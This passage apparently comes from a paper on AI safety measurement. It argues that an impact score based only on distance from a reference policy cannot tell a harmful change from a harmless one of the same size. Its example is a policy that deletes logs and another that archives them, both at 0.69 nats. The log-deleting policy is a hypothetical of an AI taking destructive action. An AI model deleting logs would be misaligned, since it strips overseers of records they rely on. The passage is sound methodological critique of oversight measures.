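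Finally, a score that depends only on distance can't separate good changes from bad ones of the same size, as Lindner and colleagues argued about impact penalties. In the log-file example from the first section, a policy that always deletes the logs is 0.69 nats from the reference, and so is a policy that always archives them. If the designers planted only the deletion, they would see the score rise from zero to 0.69 and might conclude that it detects harm. They would need to plant the archiving as well to see that a harmless change raises the score by the same amount.
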